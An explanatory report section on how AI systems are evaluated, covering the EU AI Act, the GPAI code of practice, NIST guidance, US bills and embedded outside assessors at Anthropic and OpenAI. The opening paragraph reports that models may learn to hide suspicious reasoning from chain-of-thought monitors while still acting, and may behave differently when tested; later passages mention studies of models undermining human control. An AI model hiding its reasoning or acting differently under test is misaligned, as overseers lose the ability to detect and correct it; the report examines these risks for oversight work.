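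The same problem can affect monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If training punished every suspicious thought, a model might learn to stop writing the thought down but still take the action. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce this risk. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem among the limits of fixed tests.

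These are good reasons to distrust a high score on an old test, but a low score is still useful, because a model that fails questions its developers have practised for months has a problem. The team learns much less from a pass, and should check the weekly sample of real answers before concluding that the system has improved.

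## What laws, standards and outside assessors require

A company could legally skip much of the testing calendar suggested in the previous section. The main European rules on accuracy don't apply yet, and the American guidance is voluntary. The testing rules already in force mostly concern severe risks, such as help with weapons, rather than ordinary wrong answers.

### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

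The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets detailed testing rules for *high-risk* systems. Some are stand-alone systems for listed purposes, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. Others are part of products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Some fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

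A general chatbot is usually not high-risk. If the council in the earlier examples were in an EU country, a chatbot that only explained housing benefit would probably not be high-risk either, but a system that assessed who was entitled to it would be. The acne system would probably count as a medical device and therefore as high-risk.

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, including risks from its intended use and from misuse they can reasonably foresee. Before putting the system on the market, they must test it against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so the Act requires something like a release gate. But providers choose the thresholds themselves, and for most stand-alone systems they also check their own compliance.

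Under Article 15, a high-risk system must maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The instructions for use must state that level and how the provider measured it. The article sets no minimum or formula, and it doesn't specify whether an abstention counts as an error or whether the provider must report each subject separately. A provider could try to declare the 94.7% overall accuracy from the earlier example without mentioning that 30% of the answers about housing benefit were wrong. A regulator might object that this average is not a relevant measure, but the provider would have an arguable case.

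Article 14 requires the provider to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

People can be aware of automation bias and still miss errors. A provider could arguably satisfy the Act's wording with a paragraph about the bias in the training material. A test with planted errors, like the one suggested for the acne pilot, would show much more about whether people catch mistakes, but the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

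After the system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Deployers may supply some of the data. The article sets no interval, so the plan could call for weekly samples or much less frequent ones, as long as the provider can defend the choice as proportionate to the risk.

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The delay was partly to avoid making companies comply before the technical standards were ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus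 for AI approved* explains. That is a fair reason, since "appropriate accuracy" is hard to prove without an agreed way to measure it. But the delay also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without these protections for another 16 months.

A system that is already on sale when the rules start to apply will generally have to follow them only if its design later changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to argue that replacing the underlying model is a minor change.

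### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any *systemic risks*, meaning risks that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

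The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply with Article 55. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

Signatories must evaluate models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. They must also look for other systemic risks. The code allows several methods, including question sets, attacks by specialist testers and uplift studies. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get dangerous help from a model, so sending a few blunt requests and counting the refusals is not enough.

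Signatories must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by training compute or stage of development. After release, they must update their report on a model if something seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, such as further post-training, new tools or a serious incident. If the company makes the change, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's six-monthly reassessments, described in the previous section, are similar.

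Signatories must normally also use independent evaluators. They are exempt if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exemption may matter in practice because few organisations can do this work.

Ordinary accuracy is only a small part of the code. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model features that might contribute to a systemic risk, but a wrong answer about parking permits isn't a systemic risk, even if many residents read it. Neither set of rules therefore covers most chatbot errors, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system and the errors are not severe enough for the code.

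### NIST's voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers ordinary errors more directly, but it cannot make companies follow its guidance. Its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), from July 2024, lists 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. One of the risks is *confabulation*, its term for hallucination, which it defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The profile adds that a model may invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer, which can make people trust the answer more. Overreliance and automation bias come under a separate risk, *human-AI configuration*.

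The profile recommends comparing a system's output with known correct answers and checking its sources and citations, before release and in use. It also recommends setting minimum thresholds for approving a release, involving users in tests, and not judging a system's abilities from anecdotes. A company could follow all of this and still not know how often users adopt wrong answers, because it might involve users only by asking whether they like the product.

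*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) covers deliberate harm. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST advises developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, and to estimate its dangerous abilities from earlier models before building it. They should then measure the risk, have specialists attack the safeguards, and release the model only if they can manage the remaining risk. After release, they should watch for misuse and respond to it.

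*Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which NIST published as a draft in January 2026, is the closest of the three to the methods in the section on measuring accuracy. It advises testers to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, to check a model's outputs for signs of faults in the test, to report statistical uncertainty, and to claim no more than the results support. It covers only automated tests, not experiments on users.

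### Two proposals in Congress

Two American proposals would make some outside testing compulsory, but only for catastrophic risks. One is the FRONTIER Act, the main bill, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. The other is a draft that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress and that *Politico* published on 16 October. Both would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

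Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft has no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies "periodically", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

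That condition removes only the most obvious conflict of interest, because an evaluator who reports problems may be paid in full and still not be hired again. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing could limit this by setting a minimum standard, but the draft would not let the Commerce Department set such a standard later, even if the first audits turned out to be worthless.

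Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. An evaluator who found one in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven more weeks without breaking that rule. To stop the model, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the evaluator's findings.

An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws. The promised revision does not cover the rules for evaluators.

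### How the texts compare

The table compares the texts on four points. It omits the FRONTIER Act, which resembles Anthropic's draft in dealing with catastrophic risks rather than everyday accuracy.

| Text | Is accuracy measured? | Are users tested? | How often? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes; the provider tests and declares it, with no set minimum | Not explicitly | Before sale, then monitoring without a fixed interval | Deployers see the declared figures; authorities can ask for test records |
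| EU code of practice | Only where it bears on systemic risks | Uplift studies are one option | Before release, at trigger points and after important changes | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Recommended | Recommended, but loosely defined | Before release and during use | Mostly up to the organisation |
| NIST AI 800-1 | No, misuse only | Up to the developer | Before development, before release and during use | Recommends some public reporting |
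| NIST AI 800-2 | Explains how | No | No schedule | Recommends reporting methods and uncertainty |
| Anthropic's draft | No, catastrophic risks only | Up to the evaluator | "Periodically" | The Commerce Department, if the danger is imminent |

None of these texts requires a developer to show people wrong answers and count how many they accept. This gap is serious because people using an AI system can do much worse than the system does alone, as the Oxford medical trial and the reliance experiments found.

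A buyer can fill part of the gap by contract. The council could require its supplier to follow the NIST profile, which is otherwise voluntary, to report accuracy and guess rate for each subject, and to announce model updates early enough for the council to run its own tests. A large buyer can probably get such terms, but a small shop will usually have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

### METR at Anthropic

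Some developers now let outsiders examine models and records that customers cannot see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

The six people on the team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may comment publicly on whether a deletion was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms.

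METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, work equivalent to about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

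Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A British parliamentary committee asked for the missing material, but Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. White wrote that the information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers of the public version therefore have to rely on METR's reputation.

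METR's access led to public disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the review, and METR could say when a deletion affected its conclusions.

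### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI used to require more control over what outsiders published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved publications to protect confidential information and check facts. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

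In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice.
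- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish results about internal models, and OpenAI can ask them to remove other non-public information. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests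 for access OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction, described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction helps keep Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its employees' most awkward revelations.

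Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, a criticism that seems justified on the published terms.

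### Independence and inside knowledge

A developer that tests its own model has reason to hope for good results, and it has probably looked hardest for the faults it already knows about. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation". Outsiders can also examine the company. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. Testing the model alone would not reveal a gap in that monitoring.

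Developers also have good reasons to test their own systems. They have the logs, know what changed recently, and can stop a faulty system in minutes. Some tests also need equipment that few others own. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker might achieve. It asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the work. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and published its reasons for rejecting others.

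Access is also of little use without good methods. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" for loss of control, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

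Ordinary accuracy is easier to audit. The developer can run the large test, and an outside expert can re-mark a random sample of the answers. Suppose a company reports 95% accuracy on 2,000 questions, but the expert checks 200 of the answers against sources and finds only 176 correct. That is 88%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the company's figure is almost certainly too high. The expert should also write some new questions, because re-marking can't show whether the company chose easy ones.

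Outsiders can test a public product without the company's permission. The broadcasters who audited AI answers about the news used the same assistants as everyone else and published their findings. The embedded assessors look mainly at misbehaviour and dangerous abilities, so audits like the broadcasters' are still the main independent check on everyday errors.
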